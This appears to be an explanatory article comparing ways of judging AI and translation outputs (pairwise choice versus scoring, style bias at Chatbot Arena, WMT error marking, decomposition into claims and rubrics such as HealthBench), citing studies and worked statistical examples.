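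Another test used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six language models. A judge first picked the better of two answers or scored both. The researchers then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked again. The rewritten answer overtook the other in about 35% of cases when judges picked between the two and 9% when they scored them. All three kinds of rewrite had nearly the same effect.

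A flip from the judge's first verdict isn't necessarily a mistake, since many MT-Bench questions have no single correct answer. The rewriting model, OpenAI's o3-mini, is much more capable than some of the models that wrote the originals, so it may have made their answers clearer. Scores also change less easily if a coarse scale hides small differences.

The formatting test provides firmer evidence. When an answer broke one or two of the three rules but sounded assertive, judges who chose between answers became much worse at picking the one that followed all three, while judges who scored answers stayed about as accurate as before.

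Allowing tied scores helps when two answers are equal, as Tripathi and colleagues had arranged, but hurts when one answer is better. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), a language model that scored descriptions of behaviour gave 274 of them a 0 and 731 a 9, so about half the pairs within a group tied. Comparing was more accurate than scoring for both judges in that study. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examines 3,662 pairs that tied on scores although a reference measure favoured one answer. When asked to compare the answers in these pairs, the judge picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of those cases. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the answers were close and 94.1% when they were far apart.

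### Judging each answer before comparing them

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, also used only language models as judges. They compared scoring and choosing on ordinary answers from MT-Bench and on 319 deceptive pairs, in which one answer looks polished but doesn't do what the user asked. They then tried a combination called PREPAIR:

1. The judge sees the question and one answer, and writes down that answer's strengths and weaknesses.
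2. It does the same for the other answer, without seeing the first.
3. It receives both answers and both analyses, and picks the better answer.

The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdict, in per cent.

| Judge | Deceptive: scoring | Deceptive: choosing | Deceptive: PREPAIR | Ordinary: scoring | Ordinary: choosing | Ordinary: PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52 | 36 | 54 | 52 | 61 | 61 |
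| GPT-4o mini | 78 | 68 | 78 | 62 | 67 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 78 | 81 | 55 | 68 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 86 | 86 | 52 | 69 | 70 |

Choosing between two answers worked better on ordinary answers, while scoring each one separately worked better on deceptive ones. GPT-3.5 did worse than chance when choosing within deceptive pairs, so the polish must have misled it. Ties may explain part of the advantage of choosing on ordinary answers, because two equal scores count as a tie even when the human judge had a preference.

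Jeong and colleagues asked a judge to explain its choices and read 100 explanations that ended in the wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it then chose.

PREPAIR raised accuracy on the deceptive pairs by an average of 11 percentage points across six judges. Jeong and colleagues report a 24.48% improvement, which is the average of the judges' relative gains. In a control version, the judge wrote the same analyses while seeing both answers. GPT-3.5 reached only 38% accuracy that way, compared with 54% when it saw the answers separately. Writing down strengths and weaknesses therefore isn't enough, and the judge has to assess each answer without seeing the other. The extra analyses take time, but a judge can reuse its analysis of an answer in every later comparison.

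On deceptive pairs, scoring beat comparing by 16 points when GPT-3.5 was the judge but by only 2 when GPT-4o was, and PREPAIR barely helped GPT-4o. All these judges are old by 2026 standards, so the problem may be smaller for current models.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to people. Jeong and colleagues cite psychological research from the 1970s which found that people often relied on a few superficial features when comparing complex options. Tripathi and colleagues cite work by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo on how an assertive style affects human judges. Bansal and colleagues compared human ratings with human choices, but they planted no distractions. A direct test would give the same people original and rewritten answers, some in pairs and some alone, and count the flips as Tripathi and colleagues did.

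### Votes at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a large-scale example of joint evaluation by people. Voters can't favour a famous developer because the site hides the models' names, but they can still favour a long or neatly formatted answer.

Members of the arena's team examined this problem in 2024 in an analysis called *Does Style Matter?* Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, use four features based on that analysis: the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. They add these features to the Bradley–Terry model:

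log-odds that A wins = quality of A − quality of B + sum of (weight × difference in feature)

The computer estimates the weights and the qualities together from all the votes. If two AI models are equally good but one writes longer answers and wins 60% of the votes, the ordinary statistical model would put that one 0.41 ahead. If voters favour longer answers to the same degree in other match-ups, the extended model attributes the 0.41 to length and rates the two AI models as equal.

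An answer about Accutane may be longer because it includes the pregnancy warning, but the correction treats that warning the same as filler. If better models tend to write longer answers, the correction may also attribute some of their real advantage to length. Its four features leave out flattery and confidence, which affected the judges in the study by Tripathi and colleagues.

A developer can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, Meta entered a variant of its Llama 4 model that it had tuned for the arena and that differed from the version it released. Votes for the variant were therefore poor evidence about the released model. Such tuning may require little. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models in their test more assertive, those models climbed sharply in a ranking based on language-model judges' choices between answers, but moved much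 less in a ranking based on the judges' scores.

Arena voters can also reply that both answers are bad, as the raters of Indian-language speech could. *BigCodeArena* (2025), which ranks models by users' votes on computer code, counts this reply as a tie, so its ranking loses the reply's information about general quality. Publishing the share of "both bad" votes next to each model's rating would preserve that information, although the share also depends on the model's opponents and on how hard the questions are.

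Judges who call both answers poor too often make it harder to rank the systems being compared. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), four language models compared samples of generated text. One frequently called both samples poor, which produced many ties, and its verdicts separated the systems less clearly than the other judges' did.

### How a ranking can survive biased choices

Remeli and Hardt asked whether ranking models by choices between pairs of answers gives the same order as ranking them by the number of correct answers. They took five tests with known answers, including graduate-level science questions and school mathematics, and removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers. They then gave pairs of these answers, without the answer key, to a small language model, gpt-oss-20b, and had it choose the one more likely to be correct.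 They fitted the Bradley–Terry model to these choices to rank the models that had written the answers.

On four of the five tests, the resulting ranking correlated above 0.9 with the ranking by accuracy. For the science questions, 4 of the 45 pairs of models were in the wrong order. The exception was SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge on which the judge itself could answer only 4.9% of the questions. Its choices put 11 of 55 pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with 21 when it judged single answers as correct or incorrect.

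Averaged over the five tests, comparing answers and giving direct verdicts produced about equally good rankings, though direct verdicts had a slight advantage with the strongest judge, OpenAI's o3. Comparing also took about two to five times as many verdicts. However, it produced better rankings for three of the four weak judges on SimpleQA, which matters because developers often can't tell in advance whether a judge is weak.

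The rankings held up although about 58% of the pairs contained two correct or two incorrect answers, so that the judge had to decide on something other than correctness. An example shows how this is possible. Suppose that model X answers 70% of questions correctly and model Y 60%, independently of each other. Only X is right on 28% of the questions and only Y on 18%, and on the other 54% they are both right or both wrong. If the judge picks a lone correct answer 80% of the time and otherwise favours neither model, X wins

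0.28 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.53

or 53% of the comparisons. That lead is small, but over thousands of questions it is enough to put X first. The judge can have strong preferences about style without changing this result, provided that both models benefit from them equally often.

If Y has the more appealing style and wins 60% of the undecided pairs, X's share falls to about 48% and the order reverses. A reversal is harder when the gap in accuracy is larger. If Y were right on only 40% of the questions, it would have to win about 70% of the undecided pairs to overtake X. Remeli and Hardt left out models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, which removed the closest contests, though they report that this had little effect on the correlation.

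Some preferences about style even help the ranking. Many models in the study kept repeating themselves after their final answer, and these models tended to be less accurate. Remeli and Hardt added repetition to answers in 500 pairs to test whether it affected the judge, o3. When both answers were correct or both incorrect, adding repetition to answer A cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%, and adding it to B raised A's chance to 81%. When only one answer was correct, repetition had no clear effect. Because the models that repeated themselves tended to be less accurate, the penalty for repetition moved the ranking in the right direction. When the researchers used only the pairs in which both answers were correct or both incorrect, they ranked 16% of the pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with about 10% when they used all pairs.

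A study's design can cancel out other kinds of bias, such as the effect of the order in which results are shown. In *CodeHOI* (2026), four language models compared results from AI coding agents, and swapping the order of the two results changed 11.7–20% of their choices. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so neither result gained from its position. All four judges ranked the model families in the same order.

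Levtsov and Ustalov's *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* found in computational experiments that ordinary benchmark scores gave more reliable rankings overall than pairwise comparisons did. However, those scores could underrate strong models that made rare but significant errors.

Remeli and Hardt tested only questions with known answers, whereas many arena questions have none. They also didn't test models tuned to win comparisons, and training on people's choices pushes models in that direction. If a reward model has learned to score assertive answers higher, it rewards the language model for assertiveness, and the language model can become more assertive without becoming more accurate. A bias that had little effect on the ranking of existing models could then have a large effect on the next model.

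## Marking translation errors singly and side by side

Research on machine translation helps show what comparison and decomposition each add. Professional translators have judged the same translation alone and next to another, and have compared translations with and without marking their errors. Much of this work grew out of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose yearly contest relies on people to judge the competing systems.

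### How the contest changed its method

In 2006, judges in the WMT contest scored translations on five-point scales for fluency and for adequacy, meaning how much of the original's meaning a translation kept. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* that the contest switched to ranking in 2007 because judges agreed more with each other and with their own earlier verdicts when ranking. Judges saw five translations of a sentence, so each ranking produced ten pairwise comparisons. According to *FiRE* (2026), they ordered the translations from best to worst with a human translation as a guide.

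A ranking lacks a zero point and can also be unfair. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system that is compared mostly with strong rivals looks weak unless a statistical model corrects for this. In 2016, WMT used direct assessment, in which a judge scores one translation from 0 to 100. Song and colleagues consider this method reliable when each translation receives at least 15 scores.

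Direct assessment became less useful as translation systems improved, and judges mistakenly scored good human translations below machine output. In 2021 WMT therefore adopted Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which experts mark every error they find. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a study of more than 100,000 translated passages, found that human translations were clearly better than machine translations when judged with MQM. Crowd workers' scores correlated poorly with the experts' marks, which cast doubt on earlier claims that machines had caught up with human translators. This disagreement is evidence against the crowd workers' scores only if the experts' marks are more accurate.

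Error Span Annotation (ESA), proposed in 2024, is a simpler version of MQM in which annotators mark errors but don't sort them into categories. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that this saves time and that ESA's developers believe people without expert training can do it. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes MQM and ESA as the de facto standards at WMT.

### From marks to a score

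An MQM annotator highlights the words that contain an error, picks a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and marks the error as major or minor. Each error adds penalty points to the translation's score, so lower scores are better. Song and colleagues used a version that gives 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a passage of gibberish. A translation with one major error, two minor ones and a misplaced comma therefore scores 7.1.

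Suppose a system translates a leaflet about Accutane and says the drug can be taken during pregnancy, when the original warns against it. The formula deducts 5 points for this major error. It also deducts 5 points from a translation that keeps the warning but contains five awkward phrases, so the two get the same score. ESA avoids this problem by having annotators give the final score from 0 to 100 themselves, using their marks as a guide, but this means they again need a consistent standard.

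Both methods let annotators mark omissions, because annotators can compare the translation with the original text. The physicians who judged medical answers sentence by sentence had no such text.

### Three ways to judge the same translations

Song and colleagues had professional translators judge news translations from the 2023 contest in three ways:

- **Single marking:** the annotator sees one translation and marks its errors with MQM.
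- **Side-by-side marking:** the annotator sees two translations of the same text and marks the errors in both.
- **Bare choice:** the annotator sees two translations and says which is better or much better, or that they are about the same, without marking errors.

The annotators judged 377 segments translated from Chinese into English and 104 translated from English into German. A segment is one or more sentences, and annotators see it in the context of the whole article. The same three people judged each segment in all three ways, so differences between people can't explain differences between the methods.

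For each pair of languages, Song and colleagues picked five pairs of translation systems that an automatic measure couldn't reliably tell apart. They converted each annotator's work into a verdict that one translation was better or the two were tied. When annotators had marked errors, the translation with the lower penalty counted as better. The table shows how much annotators agreed on these verdicts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

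| Segments | Single marking | Side-by-side marking | Bare choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, all | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Chinese–English, shortest third | 0.218 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| Chinese–English, longest third | 0.202 | 0.171 | 0.208 |
| English–German, all | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| English–German, shortest third | 0.193 | 0.361 | 0.314 |
| English–German, longest third | 0.231 | 0.285 | 0.165 |

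Having annotators simply choose the better translation, instead of marking errors in one translation at a time, raised alpha by only 0.020 for Chinese–English and 0.006 for English–German. The one large gain, 0.125, came in English–German when annotators both compared the translations and marked their errors. Song and colleagues suggest that choosing without marking errors is harder than it seems, because annotators have to weigh accuracy, style and other qualities all at once. Marking errors first gives them specific errors to weigh.

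The experiment leaves out a fourth combination, a single score for one translation without any marking, so it can't show how much error marking improves on ordinary scoring. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites earlier evidence that pairs of MQM annotators agreed at 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English, significantly higher agreement than among people who gave scores. Those figures come from a different study and aren't comparable with the alphas in the table.

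Agreement was low with all three methods. If a quarter of verdicts are ties and the rest split evenly, an alpha of 0.24 means two annotators give the same verdict about 50% of the time, compared with 34% by chance. At an alpha of 0.359, they agree about 58% of the time. Song and colleagues give no margins of error for the alphas and acknowledge that comparing didn't significantly increase agreement among these experts.

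Part of the disagreement must come from the choice of systems, since annotators would agree more if one system were clearly better. But developers often need to distinguish systems that are close in quality, and side-by-side marking may help most in those cases. For the two systems the automatic measure rated highest, it raised alpha from 0.156 to 0.241 in Chinese–English and from 0.115 to 0.264 in English–German.

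The Chinese–English figures also exclude one of the eight annotators, who marked about 6,900 errors in the side-by-side task, more than three times the average of the other seven. Song and colleagues dropped every segment this person had judged, which left 220 of the 377. They don't report the alphas with those segments included.

Comparing translations also helped less as segments got longer. In the longest third of English–German segments, annotators agreed less when they only chose the better translation than when they marked errors in one translation at a time. These segments averaged 129 words, about as long as Llama's answers to medical questions in the study by Bologna and colleagues. Each third contains only 34 to 74 segments, so the figures are uncertain, but they are a reason for caution in applying results from short texts to long AI answers.

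### Marking the same mistake twice

Two translations often contain the same mistake. In an example from Song and colleagues, both translations use the word "arabica" in a sentence about Brazilian coffee. An annotator who marks the word as an error in one translation should also mark it in the other. If the annotator calls a shared error major in one translation and overlooks it in the other, the first translation scores 5 points lower for a mistake that both contain.

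Such lapses were common in single marking. Of the errors that annotators marked in wording shared by both translations, they marked only 27% consistently in Chinese–English and 45% in English–German. With side-by-side marking, the figures rose to 68% and 79%, or 67% and 78% when Song and colleagues also required the category and severity to match.

Consistency improved even between translations that annotators never saw together, from 27% to 47% and from 46% to 64%. Song and colleagues think that comparing translations may have sharpened the annotators' standards. But the annotators did the single marking in 2023 and the side-by-side marking in 2024, by which time they had more experience and had already seen the same translations. If experience and familiarity explain all of this improvement, showing two translations together added about 21 points for Chinese–English and 16 for English–German,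 which is still a large effect but about half of the headline gain.

An annotator can be consistently wrong, for instance by marking a correct use of "arabica" as an error in both translations. Some evidence suggests that side-by-side marking also helps annotators notice real mistakes. With side-by-side marking, they marked more major accuracy errors in the Chinese–English translations. Song and colleagues reviewed 50 segments from one system and found that single marking had missed many of these errors. Part of the increase came from annotators reclassifying errors they had previously labelled as terminology or style.

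### Ties, winners and costs

Song and colleagues averaged the three annotators' scores for each segment and counted how often two translations tied.

| Languages | Single marking | Side-by-side marking | Bare choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

They conclude that marking translations singly creates false differences between equally good ones, which fits the finding that shared errors were marked inconsistently. But some of the ties in the bare choice may come from its coarse scale rather than from equal quality.

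All three methods picked the same winner in nine of the ten pairs of systems. In the tenth, both kinds of error marking favoured one system, while the bare choice put the other slightly ahead, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement to ties, which made up 37% of the individual choices for that pair, and warn that a bare choice can miss subtle differences.

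Their results give only limited support to that warning. At the usual 5% threshold, the difference was significant in eight of the ten pairs with the bare choice, and in six each with single marking and side-by-side marking. But the annotators' choices may partly reflect a shared taste for a certain style.

Song and colleagues estimate that a bare choice costs about a third less than MQM, so three choices cost about as much as two markings. The Spearman–Brown formula wasn't designed for alpha, so it is only a rough guide here. It gives three choices a pooled reliability of 0.48 in Chinese–English and 0.49 in English–German, compared with 0.36 and 0.38 for two single markings. If side-by-side marking costs the same as single marking, two side-by-side markings would reach 0.40 and 0.53. A developer who only wants to know which system is better may therefore do well to buy more choices, but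 fixing the system requires the marks, since a bare choice doesn't show what went wrong.

### No answer key

Nobody has an independent measure of a translation's quality, so these figures can't show which method gives the right verdict. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), a human translation came first in the ESA scores from WMT and in a repetition of the ESA procedure, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 came first under a new method with five levels of severity and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. The new method also separated all eight systems, whereas ESA sorted them into four or five groups, though a finer ranking isn't necessarily more accurate.

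When researchers add an error to a good translation, they know the damaged version should be rated worse than the original. *FiRE* describes ACES, a 2022 collection in which people or programs inserted known types of error into correct translations. Developers use ACES to test automatic measures, but giving such pairs to human annotators would show whether side-by-side marking makes the annotators more accurate as well as more consistent.

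### Revising a first set of marks

Reviewing the marks can also catch missed errors. Riley and colleagues gave professional translators news translations that already had MQM marks, which they could delete, change or add to. The marks were the annotator's own, another annotator's or an automatic system's, and the annotators didn't know which. The table shows what they did with the Chinese–English marks, as a percentage of the original number.

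| Source of the first marks | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same annotator | 11% | 8% | 81% | 30% |
| Another annotator | 25% | 13% | 62% | 59% |
| Automatic system | 29% | 23% | 48% | 174% |

Even annotators who revised their own annotations marked 30% more errors in Chinese–English and 41% more in English–German. Missed errors are therefore a major weakness of a single pass, and annotators can find some of them without comparing a second translation.

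Revision also increased agreement. Riley and colleagues compared annotators who had revised their own marks with others who had revised a colleague's, with no one contributing to both sides. These annotators agreed on which of two translations was better, or that the two were tied, in 57% of Chinese–English cases, compared with 53% before revision, and in 66% of English–German cases, compared with 57% before. But revised marks take two rounds of work, and Riley and colleagues didn't test them against the average of two independent first rounds. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2026) reports that averaging alone raised agreement by up to 0.11. The studies of essay marking have the same limitation.

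A reviser may also trust the first marks too much. To test this, Riley and colleagues planted false major errors on words that none of three earlier annotators had marked. Revisers left 13% of these unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. A few revisers account for much of this, including one who left 79% unchanged.

Revising automatic marks takes less human work because a person doesn't have to do the first round. It took 12% less time than marking from scratch in Chinese–English and 2% less in English–German, and the results generally agreed better with marks that people had made and revised. The automatic marks were a useful start even though they identified far fewer errors than human ones. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that at WMT in 2025, the best automatic systems scored 9–13% on a measure of overlap with human error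 marks, while human annotators scored 47%.

### Several translations on one screen

Zouhar and colleagues combined side-by-side viewing with ESA. Annotators see several translations together, mark the errors in each and give each its own score from 0 to 100. Descriptions of what the scores mean anchor the scale, so the results can show whether a translation is usable as well as which is best.

Professional translators tested the method on English–Japanese translations by nine AI systems and a human. Disagreement in the table is the average difference between two scores for the same translation.

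| Translations shown | Time per segment | Disagreement between annotators | Disagreement with own earlier score | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 s | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 s | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing annotators three translations side by side, which cut annotation time by 31% and gave the lowest disagreement between annotators. Annotators saved part of that time by marking fewer errors. With two translations, they spent slightly longer per marked error than with one and were less consistent with themselves. The gap between the best and worst systems' average scores shrank from 22.4 points with one translation to 18.7 with three. When scores span a narrower range, annotators will differ by fewer points even if they agree no better about which translation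 is best.

A strong translation could also make the ones shown beside it look worse. Zouhar and colleagues found that this lowered a translation's score by about 0.5 points on average, less than most of the gaps between systems. Song and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4's side-by-side score hardly changed when they paired it with a different rival.

WMT (2026) plans to show annotators several translations together in this year's contest, and lists this among its largest changes. The contest had moved from ranking translations to scoring them one at a time, and then to marking errors in them one at a time. It is now returning to comparison, but annotators will also mark errors in each translation and score it.

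### Training a program to compare

Comparing can also help an automatic judge. Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post (2026), in *PEAR*, trained a program that reads an original text and two translations, and predicts how much better one is than the other. They made its training examples by subtracting human scores:

target for A against B = human score of A − human score of B

The program's prediction should change sign when the two translations swap places. If it predicts +3 for A against B, it should predict −3 for B against A. Training therefore adds a penalty equal to the square of the two predictions' sum, so the penalty is zero when they cancel out.

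To isolate the effect of comparing, *PEAR* also includes programs of the same design and size that learned from the same data but scored one translation at a time. On a 100-point measure of agreement with human MQM verdicts, comparing raised the smaller program from 68.6 to 69.4 and the larger one from 69.0 to 69.8. The gains are small but statistically significant, and they are evidence that developers can collect ordinary scores from people and still train a program to compare. One possible reason for the gains is that subtracting two scores from the same person removes that person's leniency. Because the test measures agreement with human marks, it can't show whether the program corrects mistakes that the annotators share.

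Ranking ten systems by comparing every pair takes 45 sets of comparisons. The program needs only ten if it compares each system with a fixed reference translation, which serves as the zero point. When the researchers replaced the human reference with machine output, even from a very poor system, the program's performance relative to other automatic measures changed little.

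## Splitting a long answer into claims or criteria

A translator who marks errors breaks one hard question, how good the translation is, into many small ones that they can answer by checking the original text. Developers split up the judgement of other AI outputs too. Some divide an answer into claims and check each one, while others give the judge a list of criteria. By the 1970s, psychologists had begun studying whether people judge better when they split a judgement into parts, using quantities with known values.

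### Estimating a quantity in parts

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students to estimate quantities such as the number of pupils who dropped out of American high schools in 1969. About half of the students estimated the number directly. The rest estimated the country's population, the percentage of people in school, the percentage of school pupils in high school and the percentage of high school pupils who dropped out. Multiplying these four estimates gave the answer. The researchers measured error as a ratio, so an estimate five times too high and one five times too low both had an error of 5.

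Splitting an estimate into parts increased the median error in only one of 13 comparisons, and it helped most with the quantities students knew least about. When students estimated how many pounds of tobacco the country produced, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the estimates made in parts. Direct estimates of the number of American families were typically wrong by a factor of only 1.3 or 1.4, and splitting hardly improved them.

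Armstrong later found that splitting can also do harm. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, gave ten problems to 280 people. The table shows the average error ratio for six of them.

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the US per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
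| US bank failures in one year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |

The immigrant problem went wrong because people were as unsure about each part as about the total. Multiplying the parts also multiplies their errors. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). The middle half of the direct estimates spanned a factor of 10, while the middle half of the estimates made in parts spanned a factor of about 138. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a review of this research, warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction.

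MacGregor and Armstrong recommend splitting only for large, uncertain quantities whose parts are easier to estimate than the whole. For smaller quantities, splitting had little overall effect on six problems from two earlier studies, but it made estimates worse for three of the four problems in their own experiment. In the two problems with the worst results, people also had to estimate the American population. That figure can be looked up, but people knew it less well than the researchers had expected.

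Splitting an answer about Accutane into parts should help if the parts are easier to judge than the whole answer. "Is Accutane an antibiotic?" is easier to answer than "How good is this answer?", but "Is this answer complete?" may be nearly as hard.

### Adding up the grades

Judges of AI answers usually add or average their scores instead of multiplying them. In his 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed studies in which people predicted outcomes, such as students' later grades, from several pieces of information. A formula that put the pieces on the same scale and added them with equal weight generally predicted better than people's overall judgements did. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but poor at combining them.

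Dawes's examples support using a formula to combine the grades. They don't show that people can grade each part well, because much of the information in them came from tests and records.

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein propose a way to collect the grades. Before seeing a case, the people judging it choose a few aspects to assess. They assess each one independently and form an overall opinion only at the end. Kahneman had tried a similar procedure in the 1950s on interviews with Israeli army recruits. Interviewers scored six traits one at a time and only then gave an overall impression. By his account, this impression predicted a recruit's performance about as well as the sum of the six scores.

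### When one impression colours every grade

Judges make the assessments separately so that a mistake in one doesn't spread to the rest. Suppose that a judge grades an answer on k criteria, that the error in each grade has variance σ², and that any two errors correlate at ρ. The sum of the errors then has variance kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

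The table shows the result as a multiple of σ².

| Number of criteria | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

If errors are independent, averaging scores on four criteria cuts the error variance to a quarter of σ², the variance for a single criterion. If the errors have a pairwise correlation ρ of 0.6, four criteria cut the variance only to 0.70σ² and a hundred cut it to about 0.60σ², because it cannot fall below ρσ².

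A judge's errors on different criteria are correlated when one impression influences every grade, which psychologists call the halo effect. A patient who likes the confident tone of an answer about Accutane may grade it higher for accuracy, completeness and safety, in which case the three grades provide little more information than one.

Highly correlated grades don't prove that this has happened, since a careful writer may produce answers that are both accurate and complete. A developer can check by comparing grades from the same judge with grades from different judges. If accuracy and completeness grades correlate at 0.7 when one person gives both, but at 0.4 when two equally reliable people give one each, the difference probably comes from the single judge's own impression of each answer. Giving each criterion to a different judge removes that effect, but not a bias that all the judges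 share, such as a preference for long answers. A single judge can also grade every answer on one criterion before starting the next.

An automatic grader can judge each criterion separately. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical information in Google's AI Overviews, sent each criterion to GPT-4.1 in its own request. The model's verdict on one criterion therefore couldn't influence its verdict on another, although the same answer could still mislead it every time.

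### Cutting a text into claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits a text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. The paper applied this method to biographies written by three AI systems of the time. Whole sentences were too large a unit because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

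The researchers asked each system for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. One group of annotators cut each biography into facts, starting from a draft split by a language model. Another group checked the facts against Wikipedia and labelled each one supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score is

FActScore = number of supported facts / number of all facts

On FActScore, which measures the share of a biography's facts that are supported, ChatGPT scored 58% and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 72%. A biography with two thirds of its facts supported gets 67%, and one with a tenth supported gets 10%. Both would score zero under a rule that required every fact to be right.

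Two people each checked the same tenth of the data, and they agreed on 88–96% of the labels, depending on the system. We can learn little from these figures about how well the text was split into claims, because the checkers worked from a list that someone else had already made. The work cost $4 per biography, which implies about 10 to 16 minutes at the annotators' hourly pay of $15–25.

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared this kind of checking with whole-text ratings as ways to judge whether a summary is faithful to its source. It used 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles, averaging more than 200 words. For the whole-text ratings, three people gave each summary a single score. For the clause-level ratings, the researchers split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, which mostly produced clauses. Three people then marked each clause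 as faithful or not, and the summary's score was the percentage of faithful clauses.

| Summaries | Spread of whole-text ratings | Spread of clause-based scores |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The spread is the standard deviation between annotators on a 100-point scale. Annotators differed less in their clause-based scores in all three sets, and both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order.

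Some of this improvement comes from averaging over many clauses. A 227-word summary has perhaps 23 clauses. If annotators ignored the story and marked clauses "faithful" at random 80% of the time, their scores would have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 23), or about 8 points. That is much less than 18.5, even though the annotators would agree on individual clauses only by chance.

In a second experiment, Krishna and colleagues changed names or inserted negations in 50 clauses and left 50 others alone. Annotators judged 93% of the clauses correctly, with a kappa of 0.71. Because the researchers knew where the errors were, this is evidence that the judgments were valid. But nobody rated the same altered summaries as wholes, so it remains unclear whether whole-text raters would have caught fewer errors.

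Checking each clause took a median of 41 seconds, or roughly a quarter of an hour for 23 clauses. Annotators still had to read the source, which was about 5,000 words long for the stories. Highlighting passages that seemed relevant to a clause didn't improve accuracy, and most of the annotators questioned said the highlights couldn't replace reading the whole text. Checking only a random half of the clauses saved work and gave rankings close to those from checking all of them (a rank correlation of 0.78–0.89), but raised the spread between annotators by 30–40%.

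### HealthBench and its criteria

A rubric splits the judgement of quality into separate criteria, rather than splitting the text into claims. OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, is a prominent example for medical answers. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that it contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. According to The National Law Review's *HealthBench*, the physicians helped define and write the criteria, which cover accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication and instruction following.

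A grader says whether an answer meets each criterion, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Negative points are for things an answer should avoid. The score is

score = points earned / total of the positive points

An invented rubric for the Accutane question shows how this works, using the physician's answer and Llama's from the study by Bologna and colleagues.

| Criterion | Points | Physician's answer | Llama's answer |
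|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of severe birth defects | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Says to stop the drug at once if pregnant | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Mentions pregnancy tests and two forms of birth control | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Says the drug can kill the fetus | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains that the drug is not an antibiotic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Says the drug is safe in pregnancy | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 23 | 25 |

The physician's answer scores 77% and Llama's scores 83%. Unlike a choice between the two answers, these scores have a fixed zero, and each row shows what an answer lacked.

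Experts can disagree even on yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1 does the routine grading in HealthBench, and to check it, OpenAI collected 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts from physicians on whether answers met certain criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that physicians split on 22.5% of the cases, most of which had two graders. Since physicians said "yes" 77% of the time, two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance, so agreement of 77.5% gives a kappa of only about 0.36.

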